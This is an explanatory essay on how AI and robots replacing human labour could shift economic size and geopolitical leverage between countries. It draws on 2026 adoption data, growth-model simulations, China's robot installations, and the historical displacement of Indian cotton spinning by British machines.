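# How AI substitution for human labour could become geopolitical leverage: mechanisms and historical precedents

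## What leverage is, and how far AI now substitutes for labour

Geopolitical leverage is a country's ability to get another government or a foreign firm, by threat or reward, to make a sacrifice it would not otherwise make. Countries have gained it from trade, credit, oil and armies, and artificial intelligence may become another source. AI systems now do some paid work, and robots may follow. A country that controls such machines could become richer than its rivals or sell them something they can't do without. In *AI's Economic Winners*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Patterson (2026) expects AI's effect on national economies to "help define the global balance of power". How much it does so depends on how far machines replace paid work and how a country can use the resulting advantage to influence others.

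### Power and the outside option

In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl gave a widely used definition of power: A has power over B insofar as A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". This definition is broad enough to include persuasion. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) starts from Dahl's definition and narrows it to something an economist can calculate with.

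The target of a demand can comply or refuse. If it complies, it loses something by meeting the demand, but it keeps its dealings with the country that made the demand and receives any reward on offer. Let *C* be how well the target does if it complies, before subtracting the loss *d* from meeting the demand. Let *O*, its outside option, be how well it does if it refuses and bears the consequences. The target complies only if *C* − *d* is at least *O*, so the demanding country's leverage is *C* − *O*, the largest loss the target will accept.

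Suppose a country has an income of 100 while trade flows, and its income would drop to 90 if a supplier cut it off. The supplier can extract concessions worth up to 10. If the country finds a second supplier, so that refusing the first one's demands would leave it with 97, the most the first supplier can extract falls to 3, even though that supplier is as rich as before. If the first supplier then offers aid worth 5 as a reward for complying, the country's income from complying, before concessions (*C*), rises to 105, and the most the supplier can extract rises to 8.

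Clayton and colleagues describe a threat that worked during the Suez crisis of 1956. The pound was under speculative attack, and the United States threatened to stop supporting Britain's reserves. Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from the canal zone rather than risk a currency crisis. Sanctions on Russian oil and gas after the invasion of Ukraine had less effect because Russia could sell to China and India instead.

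Size and dependence can both widen the gap between complying and refusing. A large economy has more aid to give, a bigger market to close and more money for arms, and it can usually withstand a dispute for longer. A small country can still make others dependent on it if it controls a chokepoint, an input that buyers need and can't easily replace. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, which makes the photolithography machines that chipmakers use to produce advanced computer chips. Clayton and colleagues point out that withholding these machines from China has force only to the extent that China can't buy or build a close substitute. Size and dependence often occur together, since exporters depend on big markets.

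Leverage can also weaken before anyone uses it, because a government that expects a cut-off can start making the input at home. In Clayton and colleagues' model, threats provoke this kind of defence much more than offers of aid do, because a government that refuses an offer is no worse off than before.

### Replacing tasks and assisting workers

Labour substitution means machines or software doing tasks that people used to do for pay. Because a job is a bundle of tasks, a firm can automate many of them before anybody loses a job. A bookkeeper, for example, enters invoices, chases late payers and explains the cash position to the owner, and software may take over only the invoices. Automated labour is the work that the machines or software do, counted as an input to production as human work is.

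Much AI use so far assists workers who keep their tasks. According to figures published by the US National Academies, 66% of firms report using AI solely to augment tasks, and of the firms that have replaced tasks with AI, 71% have replaced only a small number. AI can still reduce the number of jobs without fully taking over any task. If a tool lets four bookkeepers do the work of five, and customers want no more bookkeeping than before, the firm needs one fewer bookkeeper. But if cheaper bookkeeping brings in new customers, the firm may keep all five.

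Substitution also changes who gets the income. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers; the rest goes mainly to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. Say a firm stops paying a clerk $40,000 a year and pays an AI company $10,000 for the same work. The $30,000 saved goes to the firm's owners or, where competition is strong, to its customers through lower prices. If the AI company is foreign, the $10,000 leaves the country.

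A government that wanted to command automated labour would need some control over models, compute and, for physical work, robots and the factories that build them. Models are trained programs, and the most capable at any time are called frontier models. A model is a set of files, which anyone who has them can copy at almost no cost. Developers release some models as open-weight, meaning that others may download and run them without asking permission. Compute is the chips and data centres that train and run the models. It is bulky, uses a lot of electricity and cannot be copied by downloading. The models, compute, robots and factories may be in different countries.

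### How far substitution had gone by late 2026

AI companies are heavy users of their own products, so they offer an early view of AI substituting for labour. *Research acceleration* (2026), by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, tracks the company's coding agents, which are AI models that write code, run it and act on the results over many steps. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, for research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

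OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they hand over, so some of the rise could come from different assignments rather than better agents. The rate also varies with the kind of work. It was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent labour a day in October, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days, though OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower. In answer to a hypothetical question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents.

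METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long they take human testers. On its earlier measure, the length of task that frontier models could finish was doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that takes judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models have an advantage in coding and mathematics because a computer can check their answers and developers can train on the results, but much of the work employers pay for can't be checked this way.

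Outside the AI companies, use is widespread but mostly shallow. A quarter of American business establishments use AI, according to Census Bureau data reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. The trend is less clear than the current level. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) traces the series from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The series then jumped to about 18% because the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, rather than only in producing goods and services.

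The figure depends just as much on how one counts. Large firms adopt AI more often. In the October 2026 data charted by Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 staff had adopted it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, put adoption around the turn of the year at 18% of firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by workforce. A Federal Reserve note (2026) compares the 18% with two other surveys from late 2025. One found that 78% of firms used AI, weighted by employment, and the other found that 41% of the labour force used generative AI. These numbers can all be right, but none of them measures how much work the AI does.

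The hours AI saves are a better guide to how far it substitutes for labour. About 55% of American workers had used AI for at least one of 11 work tasks by March 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). Of those who had used it at work in the previous week, 31% thought it had saved them one to two hours, and a quarter thought less than one. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Over the next three, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% on average and cut employment by 0.7%, so roughly half the gain in output per worker would come from more output and half from fewer workers. They answered before the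 agents' success rates at OpenAI doubled, so the forecast may be too low.

The effect on jobs is small enough that people still dispute it. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Lichtenberg reports. The count leaves out hiring freezes and unreplaced departures, which are probably how a cautious employer would cut staff. As of June, Goldman's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. Construction tied to data centres, meanwhile, was 319,000 jobs above its usual trend, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished. When the Census Bureau surveyed firms in the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% said AI had raised their headcount in the previous six months, 2.0% said it had lowered it, and 95.7% said it had made no difference, Tabarrok reports.

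AI is further behind in physical work. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes an experiment in which general-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, controlled a simulated humanoid. Each model practised ten household and light industrial tasks five times each, then attempted each task in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes; Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, came second with 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor, and every model could walk the robot to a goal. But across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. A simulation also leaves out worn joints, bad weather and people getting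 in the way, so 61 is not an estimate of how well the same model would do in a warehouse.

### Who has the models and the chips

American firms lead, and Chinese firms come second. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that the United States produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, China 15 and Europe three. Compute is more concentrated. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined power of the linked chips that train and run AI models) and China had 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. These figures are old for a field that moves this fast. The model counts also don't measure how far apart the best models are, and neither set of figures covers robots or factories. The robot in the Artificial Analysis test was a model of the G1, which the Chinese company Unitree makes, so the best-performing AI and the robot in that small experiment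 came from different countries.

American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, nearly twelve times China's, according to Patterson, who cautions that Chinese state spending makes the comparison misleading. But on her figures, about 37% of the world's top AI researchers now work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. She also doubts that leading in frontier models means gaining most from them, because the gains also depend on a country's labour market, public finances and willingness to adopt AI. A country that gains little overall may still have leverage if it dominates one input. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for advanced AI chips, relies on critical minerals whose supply China dominates.

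### From substitution to leverage

The argument that automation brings leverage starts with machines taking over tasks, which makes output cheaper or more plentiful. The country that controls the machines then gains a larger economy, sells work that others come to depend on, or collects income from abroad. Any of these can help it make another country worse off for refusing its demands, or pay to reward that country for agreeing.

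Each step can fail. Substitution may stall on tasks that need judgement, or on physical tasks such as folding laundry. Competition may pass the savings to foreign customers through lower prices, leaving the producing country little better placed than its buyers. A bigger economy gives a country little leverage over a target that can trade with someone else, and dependence ends once the target finds a good enough alternative. The income may go to shareholders whom no government can easily tax.

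Even a country with every apparent advantage has to act through private firms, because they hold the technology. Segal thinks those firms could decide on their own to cut weaker states off from models or compute, for example in a dispute over taxes. They can also clash with their own government. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon quarrelled over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using its model, Claude, to support operations in Iran. A government that can't agree terms with its own AI company may find it hard to use that company's products to threaten other countries.

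## How automated labour enlarges an economy beyond its population

A country with few people can seldom match the output of a populous rival once both use the same technology. Machines that do people's jobs could let a small country overcome that limit and gain leverage from a larger economy, because it can build or buy machines much faster than it can raise new workers.

### Population as a basis of power

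Population affects a country's power largely through what people produce. *Population, Power, and Security*, a comparison of the United States and China by Montoya, Atkinson and colleagues, argues that population trends affect the supply of labour, economic growth, technological capacity and military recruitment. Ageing also leaves a government with more pensioners and fewer taxpayers, so it has less money for its armed forces or for lending abroad.

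The size of an economy depends on output per worker as well as population. In 1950 the United States produced 27.3% of world output with about 6% of the world's people, because American workers produced far more than most workers elsewhere. By 2024 its share of output was 15%. These output estimates appear in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026), a study that simulates the world economy to 2100.

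Technology spreads between countries more easily than people do, so a populous country that catches up in productivity ends up with the larger economy. Many economists expected China to overtake the United States for this reason. In a 2018 essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Kenneth Rogoff disagreed, arguing that AI could turn China's abundant labour into a handicap.

China's labour supply is already shrinking. Chinese women now have about 0.99 children each and American women 1.62, according to Montoya and colleagues. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration. In the United Nations' 2024 projections, the number of Chinese aged 25 to 54 falls from 660 million in 2017 to 459 million in 2050, while the number of Americans in that age group rises from 133 million to 144 million. Higher birth rates would take about two decades to produce more workers.

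### Adding machines to the workforce

Economists use a production function to relate an economy's output to its inputs. A simple one that includes automated labour is:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × (*H* + *M*)^(2/3)

*Y* is output, *K* is ordinary capital such as buildings and vehicles, *H* is the number of human workers and *M* is the number of machine workers. One machine worker is enough automated labour to do one person's work. *A* is productivity, or how much output a country gets from given inputs. The exponents add up to one, so a country that doubles both its capital and its combined workforce doubles its output.

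Take two countries with the same productivity and the same capital per worker. The first has 170 million workers and the second 750 million, roughly the workforces of the United States and China. Without machines, the second country's economy is 4.4 times as large. (China's real economy has no such lead, because its productivity is lower. Benzell and colleagues put it at 37% of the American level in 2017, when the two economies were about the same size on their measure.)

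If each country adds a billion machine workers, the combined workforces become 1.17 billion and 1.75 billion, and the second country's lead shrinks to 1.5 to 1. If the first country instead adds three billion while the second adds one billion, the first country's economy becomes 1.8 times as large as the second's, because its two billion extra machine workers outnumber the second country's 580 million extra human workers.

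These ratios assume that ordinary capital grows along with the number of machine workers. A billion machine drivers would be of little use without more vehicles. If each side gained a billion machine workers overnight, with no new buildings or equipment, the formula would give a ratio of 2.1 to 1. The ratio would fall towards 1.5 to 1 as investment caught up.

Machine workers can also leave a government with more to spare than human workers would, because people consume much of what they make. Suppose two economies each produce 100. One has 80 people who each need 1 to live on, and the other has 20 such people and many machines. The first has 20 left over for aid, arms and other uses. The second has 80, minus the cost of running and replacing the machines. But in the example with a billion machine workers on each side, the first country's human workers would earn only about a tenth of its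 income, down from two-thirds. Most of the rest would go to the owners of the machines and other capital, so the government would need a way to tax those owners.

### Work that still needs people

The formula treats machines as perfect substitutes for people, but current AI is weak at work that takes judgement and at many physical tasks.

Suppose every delivery takes an hour of paperwork and an hour of carrying, and machines can do only the paperwork. Staff who used to split their time can now carry parcels all day, so the number of deliveries doubles. After that, more machines would add nothing. More generally, if a fraction *s* of the work needs people, and the tasks have to be done in fixed proportions, machines can multiply the effective workforce by at most 1/*s*. If machines can't do half of all work, both countries double their output and the second is again 4.4 times as large as the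 first, however many machines the first has.

Most production is more flexible than that. A shop, for instance, can put more effort into its website and less into its sales floor. The middle column of the table shows a moderate case in which half the work needs people, but 1% more machine work makes up for 1% less human work. All the figures assume that ordinary capital has caught up.

| Machine workers | Machines can do all work | Half needs people, flexible mix | Half needs people, fixed mix |
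|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 1 billion in each country | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| 3 billion in the first, 1 billion in the second | 0.55 | 1.2 | 4.4 |

*Output of the second country (750 million people) divided by output of the first (170 million people).*

In the flexible case, having three times as many machines closes most of the gap for the first country but doesn't put it ahead. Better machines could help it more than extra ones. If its machines could do 90% of the work while the second country's could still do only half, and the mix of tasks were fixed, its effective workforce could reach at most ten times its human workforce, or 1.7 billion, compared with at most 1.5 billion for the second. A small country trying to outgrow a large one would therefore probably gain most by automating the tasks that limit progress on all the others.

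### When adopting machines pays

A country may also choose not to use the machines. If a machine costs $20,000 a year and does one person's job, it saves money for a firm that pays $50,000 for the job but not for one that pays $10,000. Benzell and colleagues include this choice in their model of the world economy, which groups more than 150 countries, home to 99% of the world's people, into 17 regions. Simulated people work, save, have children and retire, and governments tax them and pay pensions. Migration follows UN projections, but capital can move to wherever it earns the highest return after tax.

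The model represents AI as a rise in capital's share of income rather than as extra workers. In the United States that share was 34% in 2017. At the current pace of automation it reaches 37% by 2050, and in the "transformative AI" scenario it reaches 60%. Each year, every region produces with either its 2017 technology or the latest, more capital-intensive one, whichever gives more output.

A simplified version with one kind of worker shows why the switch depends on wages. Let *k* be capital per worker, scaled so that the two technologies are equally productive at *k* = 1. Output per worker is then *k*^0.34 with the old technology and *k*^0.60 with the new one. At *k* = 4, switching raises output from 1.6 to 2.3. At *k* = 0.5, it lowers output from 0.79 to 0.66, because the new technology relies more on capital, which is scarce in that region. Firms use a lot of capital per worker where wages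 are high relative to the cost of capital, so high-wage regions switch first.

With transformative AI, the United States and a region made up of Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong switch in 2018, one year after the simulation starts. Western Europe follows in 2022, Russia in 2034 and China in 2042. India, Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa don't switch before 2100. At the current pace of automation, China switches in 2024. Transformative AI delays its switch by 18 years because Chinese labour is at first so cheap that replacing it with the large amount of capital required isn't profitable.

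Capital then moves to the regions that have switched. If investors require a gross return of 10%, an economy can employ capital worth 3.4 years of output when 34% of its income goes to capital, and six years' worth when 60% does. The extra demand for the world's savings raises the global interest rate in 2050 to 7.4%, instead of 2.8%. Regions that haven't switched also pay the higher rate, without the new technology to justify it, so they invest less.

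The results for 2100, using the UN's 2024 population projections, are:

| | Current pace of automation | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| US share of world output | 14.4% | 25.3% |
| China's share of world output | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa's share of world output | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| Sub-Saharan output per head, relative to the US | 4.6% | 1.6% |

Sub-Saharan Africa's output is 23% lower in absolute terms than it would be at the current pace, while American output is 115% higher. World output in 2050 is only 2% higher, so most of the early adopters' gains at that date come at the expense of other regions. By 2100, after decades of extra saving, world output is 23% higher.

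A country that defied the United States and lost access to its market would be hurt more if America produced a quarter of the world's output instead of a seventh. It could still trade with the other three-quarters of the world economy, including China, so its alternatives might remain good.

Population still has a large effect in this model. The UN's older 2017 projections give China about 1.03 billion people in 2100 instead of 635 million. When Benzell and colleagues combine those projections with transformative AI, China ends the century with 29.5% of world output and the United States with 20.3%. At the current pace of automation, ending all net immigration to the United States from 2025 cuts its share of world output in 2100 from 14.4% to 9.2%, a loss about half as large as the gain from transformative AI.

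Ageing also affects how much of a country's output its government can use abroad. At the current pace, Chinese pension spending rises from 4.9% of output in 2017 to 15.1% in 2100. Transformative AI enlarges the economy enough to cut the average tax burden on income in 2100 from 43.5% to 26.3% in China and from 47.0% to 25.9% in the United States. But wages make up less of the economy, which strains pensions that depend on payroll taxes, and the American payroll tax rate rises from 28.2% to 37.5%.

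### How much depends on the assumptions

The American lead depends heavily on a productivity gap that Benzell and colleagues assume. They set each region's productivity growth to match an older forecast of national incomes. On that path China rises from 37% of the 2017 American level to 104% by 2100, but the United States rises to 137%, so China is still about a quarter behind. They give sub-Saharan Africa no catch-up growth at all, which largely explains why it never switches. The model therefore shows what AI would do on the assumption that the United States, today's productivity leader, stays ahead.

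The model's treatment of AI as a rising capital share matters just as much, because it makes automation expensive. A region must bring in a lot of capital before the new technology pays. That may fit present conditions, since the $2,400 of AI that the median OpenAI researcher used each working day, at list prices, would buy many hours of skilled labour in most countries. But if the price of automated labour fell far enough, replacing even low-paid workers would be profitable, and China or India might have no reason to wait. The model also leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of research. That effect could make growth accelerate and might favour early adopters even more.

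All regions in the model make the same single good. In reality, countries that don't automate could buy cheap machine-made goods from those that do and specialise in work that machines do badly. Trade could also hurt them if machines lower the price of what they sell.

Cristian Alonso and co-authors at the International Monetary Fund explored that possibility in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020). Their model has an advanced country and a developing one that differ only in productivity. AI takes the form of robots that substitute closely for workers, much like the *M* in the production function above. As robots improve, the advanced country gains more, because high wages have already led it to use more of them. Capital flows to it from the developing country, whose output falls for a time. In a version where robots replace only unskilled workers, the goods those workers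 make can become cheaper, and a country that relies on producing them may stay poorer permanently.

Two models that represent AI differently thus produce a similar divergence, which makes the result more credible than either would alone. But both start with a productivity gap and assume that capital can cross borders to exploit it, which governments may not allow. In Benzell and colleagues' model, foreigners own over half of America's capital stock in 2100 even at the current pace of automation, and Chinese savers are large lenders, with about a third of their wealth abroad. If Washington refused Chinese money, or Beijing kept it at home, the United States would have to save more or grow less, and China could automate with its own savings.

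### Robots in China

The model's prediction of a long wait is easiest to doubt for China. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 20% more than the year before and 59% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The United States came second with almost 38,500. In Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the federation's president credits a national robotics strategy that China began ten years ago. A government that supports robots for strategic reasons can bring them in before wages are high enough to justify them.

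China is not especially automated relative to its workforce, though. Its factories had 2,027,000 robots in 2024, according to the federation's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). That came to 166 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, which puts China 22nd in the world in the federation's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*. South Korea had 1,220 per 10,000, Germany 449, Japan 446 and the United States 307. Countries with high wages generally have more robots per worker, as the theory of adoption predicts.

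China's huge installation figure also reflects the size of its factory workforce. The federation's numbers imply that China has about 122 million manufacturing workers and the United States about 13 million. The United States had 8.4% of the world's 4.66 million robots in 2024, according to the *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025). Although China added far more robots in total in 2025, it added about 29 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with about 30 in the United States.

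Daniel Ekwall, Per Ödling and Daniel Hjelmgren argue in an article for the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences that a "robotic dividend" is replacing the advantage China used to get from its growing workforce. They point out that China still leads in exports such as toys and textiles, even though its working-age population has shrunk since 2012 and its employment in labour-intensive industries has dropped by a quarter since 2011. They conclude that automation will make population size less important to industrial power and may deprive poorer countries of the factory jobs through which China grew rich.

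Some of their evidence is out of date. They cite 5,700 robots installed in Chinese textile, leather and clothing factories in 2024, and an 86% rise in food and drink installations. Popa (2026) reports in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* that textile installations fell by 92% in 2025, and food and drink installations by 37%. Electronics, cars and metalworking took most of the new robots. This weakens the claim that robots already explain China's lead in clothing, though one bad year doesn't prove that robots can't sew. Chinese firms may have stayed competitive through better organisation, suppliers and ordinary machinery.

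Robots are also still too few to offset the decline in China's workforce. If each did the work of five people, a generous assumption, China's 2 million robots would add the equivalent of 10 million workers, a little over 1% of its workforce. If China installed 400,000 more a year until 2050 and none wore out, it would have about 12 million, doing the work of 60 million people. By then, the number of Chinese aged 25 to 54 would have fallen by 200 million since 2017. To make up the difference, China would need much more capable robots or software that does a large share of office work.

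### Ageing in East Asia and slow gains for firms

South Korea, Japan, China, Taiwan and Singapore treat AI as a way to cope with scarce labour, according to *From Labor Scarcity to AI Society* (Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang, 2026). Their workforces are shrinking, many graduates lack the skills that open jobs require, and law and politics limit immigration. Americans tend to worry about AI's effect on office workers, whereas these governments also want to use it in factories, farms and low-paid services. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 directs AI research towards physical uses and treats robots as main drivers of growth, according to the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

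Labour shortages make automation politically easier, since a machine that fills a vacancy puts nobody out of work. But much of the gain would only offset the loss of workers. The UN expects South Korea's population to fall from 52 million to 22 million by 2100. If machines replaced every missing worker, its economy would just match what it could have produced with a stable population. Automation would let an ageing country keep influence it might otherwise lose, while a country with a growing workforce could use the same machines to gain influence.

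Neither can benefit until its firms use the machines productively, which is happening slowly. In a McKinsey survey from August 2026, only 37% of respondents reported any effect of AI on their company's operating profit. Use is spreading mainly among large firms. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% the year before. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

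Profit is an imperfect measure of progress because competing firms can pass their savings from AI on to customers. Staffing indicates more directly whether machines are replacing workers, and it too has changed more slowly than managers expected. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but a year later only 14% reported a reduction, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. For the following year, 39% expect a reduction.

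## How Britain's cotton machines displaced Indian textile workers

A country where wages are too low to make automation profitable can still lose work to machines abroad, as India did in the nineteenth century. In 1700 India was the world's leading exporter of cotton cloth, which its people spun and wove by hand. By 1880 British mills supplied more than half of the cotton goods that Indians used. Britain also conquered India during this period, so some of the change may be due to British rule.

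### How machines overcame a sixfold wage gap

British workers in the early 1700s earned over four times as much as Indian workers, according to *Lancashire, India, and shifting competitive advantage in cotton textiles, 1700-1850* (Broadberry and Gupta, 2009). Broadberry and Gupta's earlier version of the study, *Cotton Textiles And The Great Divergence*, reports that around 1770 a weaver in Lancashire, the centre of the British cotton industry, earned about nine shillings a week, while an Indian weaver earned one and a half.

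The wage gap was much smaller when measured in food instead of silver. *The early modern great divergence* (Broadberry and Gupta, 2006) found that wages in the advanced parts of India and China bought about as much grain as wages in north-western Europe. But British and Indian cloth competed for the same foreign customers, who paid in silver, so the silver cost of labour mattered to British manufacturers. They couldn't afford to copy Indian methods at British wages, and Broadberry and Gupta think this pushed them towards machines. Other historians doubt that high wages prompted the inventions.

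For fine yarn the most important machine was the mule, which Samuel Crompton introduced in 1779. It stretched and twisted dozens of threads at once, each on its own spindle. Harold Catling, in a 1970 history of the mule, estimated how many hours of work it took to spin 100 pounds of cotton into fine yarn:

| Method | Hours |
|---|---|
| Hand spinning in India, about 1780 | 50,000 |
| Crompton's mule, 1780 | 2,000 |
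| Mule with 100 spindles, 1790 | 1,000 |
| Power-assisted mule, 1795 | 300 |
| Roberts' automatic mule, 1825 | 135 |

*After the great inventions* (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022) points out that these figures overstate the gains from the first machines. The yarn was so fine that a pound of it was 38 miles long. Nobody in Britain spun yarn like this before the mule, so Catling had to take his starting figure from Indian spinners. For the coarser yarn that British hand spinners made, the first machines raised a worker's daily output only three to six times. By the early 1830s, a worker produced about 100 times as much as a hand spinner, because the machines had become larger and faster and needed fewer people to run them.

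Most Indians wore coarse cloth. A survey by Francis Buchanan Hamilton, a Scottish physician who worked for the East India Company, suggests that an Indian woman needed about 10,000 hours to clean and spin 100 pounds of cotton into coarse yarn. In Britain in 1850, preparing and spinning the same weight took roughly 100 hours, based on Maw and colleagues' figures for output per worker and assuming a 12-hour day.

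Machines make up for high wages once the gap in output per worker is wider than the gap in pay. Broadberry and Gupta estimate that around 1770 a British cotton worker produced about 2.5 times as much as an Indian one, largely because Lancashire used one man per loom where India used two or three. The British worker earned six times as much, so labour cost 2.4 times as much per piece of cloth in Britain as in India. By 1820 the British worker produced about 16 times as much and earned 5.2 times as much, which brought Britain's labour cost per piece down to about a third of India's.

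The estimate for 1820 is rough because Broadberry and Gupta infer the rise in British productivity from the falling price of British cotton exports and assume that Indian productivity didn't change. But even if British workers had produced only eight times as much as Indian workers, British labour would still have cost less per piece.

### When British cloth took over

In 1792–93, British manufacturers paid nearly five times the Indian price for raw cotton because their own demand had outrun supply. By 1822–23, after American planters had expanded production, they paid only about a quarter more than Indian producers did. Broadberry and Gupta therefore conclude that the shift, which had begun by the late eighteenth century, was completed after the Napoleonic Wars.

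British cloth displaced Indian cloth in Britain first, from about the 1780s. British cotton exports rose from £0.8 million a year in the mid-1780s to £16.3 million twenty years later. In West Africa, which was far from both countries, Indian and British cottons had roughly equal market shares in the late eighteenth century, but British cottons took a decisive lead after 1815.

Indian exporters lost some markets much faster than others. Between the 1790s and the 1830s, their sales to Britain fell from 2.2 million pieces of cloth a year to 271,000, a drop of almost 90%. Their total exports fell by only a third, from 4.5 million pieces to 3 million.

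In India itself, British goods were still a small part of the market in the early 1830s. Thomas Ellison, a Victorian writer on the cotton trade, put their share at 3.9% in 1831–35, 35.3% in 1856–60 and 58.4% in 1880–81. He had to guess how much cotton the average Indian used, so these percentages are approximate. Shipping costs protected Indian producers at home. The coarseness of their cloth probably did too, since mechanisation cut the price of coarse yarn much less than that of fine yarn.

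Hand-spinning as much cotton as India imported from Britain each year in the late 1850s would, by a rough calculation, have taken more than five million women working full-time. Ellison's figures for 1856–60 imply that India imported about 160 million pounds of British cotton goods a year, and at the rate in Buchanan Hamilton's survey, a woman spinning full-time made about 30 pounds of coarse yarn a year. About 55,000 mill workers could spin the same amount at the British productivity of 1850. India probably lost fewer full-time jobs than the estimate of five million suggests, because people buy more cloth when it is cheap. But many Indian women spun part-time, so the number who lost some income could have been higher.

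Weavers did better than spinners. Tirthankar Roy, an economic historian of India, stresses that handlooms survived throughout the colonial period. Cheap machine-made yarn put hand spinners out of work but lowered costs for hand weavers. Weavers also specialised in patterned cloth that power looms made badly. Handicraft production for the Indian market began to decline only after 1850, about two decades after India became a net importer of cloth.

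Nobody counted these workers at the time. *Indian deindustrialization revisited*, an article in the *Economic History Review*, estimates employment between 1800 and 1940 from the total quantity of inputs used and plausible figures for output per worker. An error in either would change the estimate, which helps explain why historians still disagree about how many jobs disappeared.

### India's share of world manufacturing

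In 1982 the economic historian Paul Bairoch published estimates of how manufacturing shifted between countries. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, a table from a history textbook, gives these shares of world output:

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9% | 4.3% | 19.9% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| India (including present-day Pakistan) | 24.5% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
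| China | 32.8% | 33.3% | 19.7% | 12.5% | 6.2% |

Bairoch's estimates of output per person suggest that India's total output fell, not just its share of world output. On a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100, India fell from 7 in 1750 to 1 in 1900, while Britain rose from 10 to 100. India's population would have had to grow about sevenfold to keep total output steady, and it grew much less.

Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, which reprints the index, calls the data "far from perfect". India had no national census before the 1870s and no reliable count of what its households made, so the table's decimal places are spurious. But even a large error would not erase the broad decline. If Bairoch's estimate of Indian output in 1750 was twice the true level, India's share that year was about 14%, still far above its share in 1900.

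On Bairoch's index, India's manufacturing output per person was the same in 1830 as in 1800, then halved by 1860 as British cloth entered the Indian market. But the index covers all manufacturing, not just textiles, and rests on thin evidence, so it can't show that cotton imports caused the fall.

### What the machines did and what British rule did

British rule in India began before mechanisation. The East India Company, a British trading firm with its own army, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757 and gained the right to collect the province's taxes in 1765. Crompton's mule followed in 1779, and British cloth didn't reach Indian buyers in large amounts until the 1830s.

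Conquest made the textile trade worse for Bengal's weavers but did not end it. Broadberry and Gupta report that after 1760 the Company sometimes offered weavers less than they needed to cover their costs, and in some regions it was probably a large enough buyer to hold prices down. Yet its cloth shipments to Britain from its three main trading centres in India grew from about 470,000 pieces a year in the late 1750s to about 937,000 in the early 1790s. Exports to Britain collapsed when British machine-made cloth became cheaper. The Company closed its trading station at Dacca, a centre of fine weaving, in 1818. The historian Debendra Bijoy Mitra attributes the closure to falling English prices rather than to freight costs or British import duties.

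David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson argued in 2008 that rising grain prices had already hurt India's textile industry before British factories did. As the Mughal Empire broke up in the eighteenth century, war, heavier rents and droughts made grain more expensive. Spinners and weavers then needed higher money wages to feed themselves, which raised the price of Indian cloth. Clingingsmith and Williamson think this explains much of the industry's decline up to about 1810, and that British factories explain most of it afterwards.

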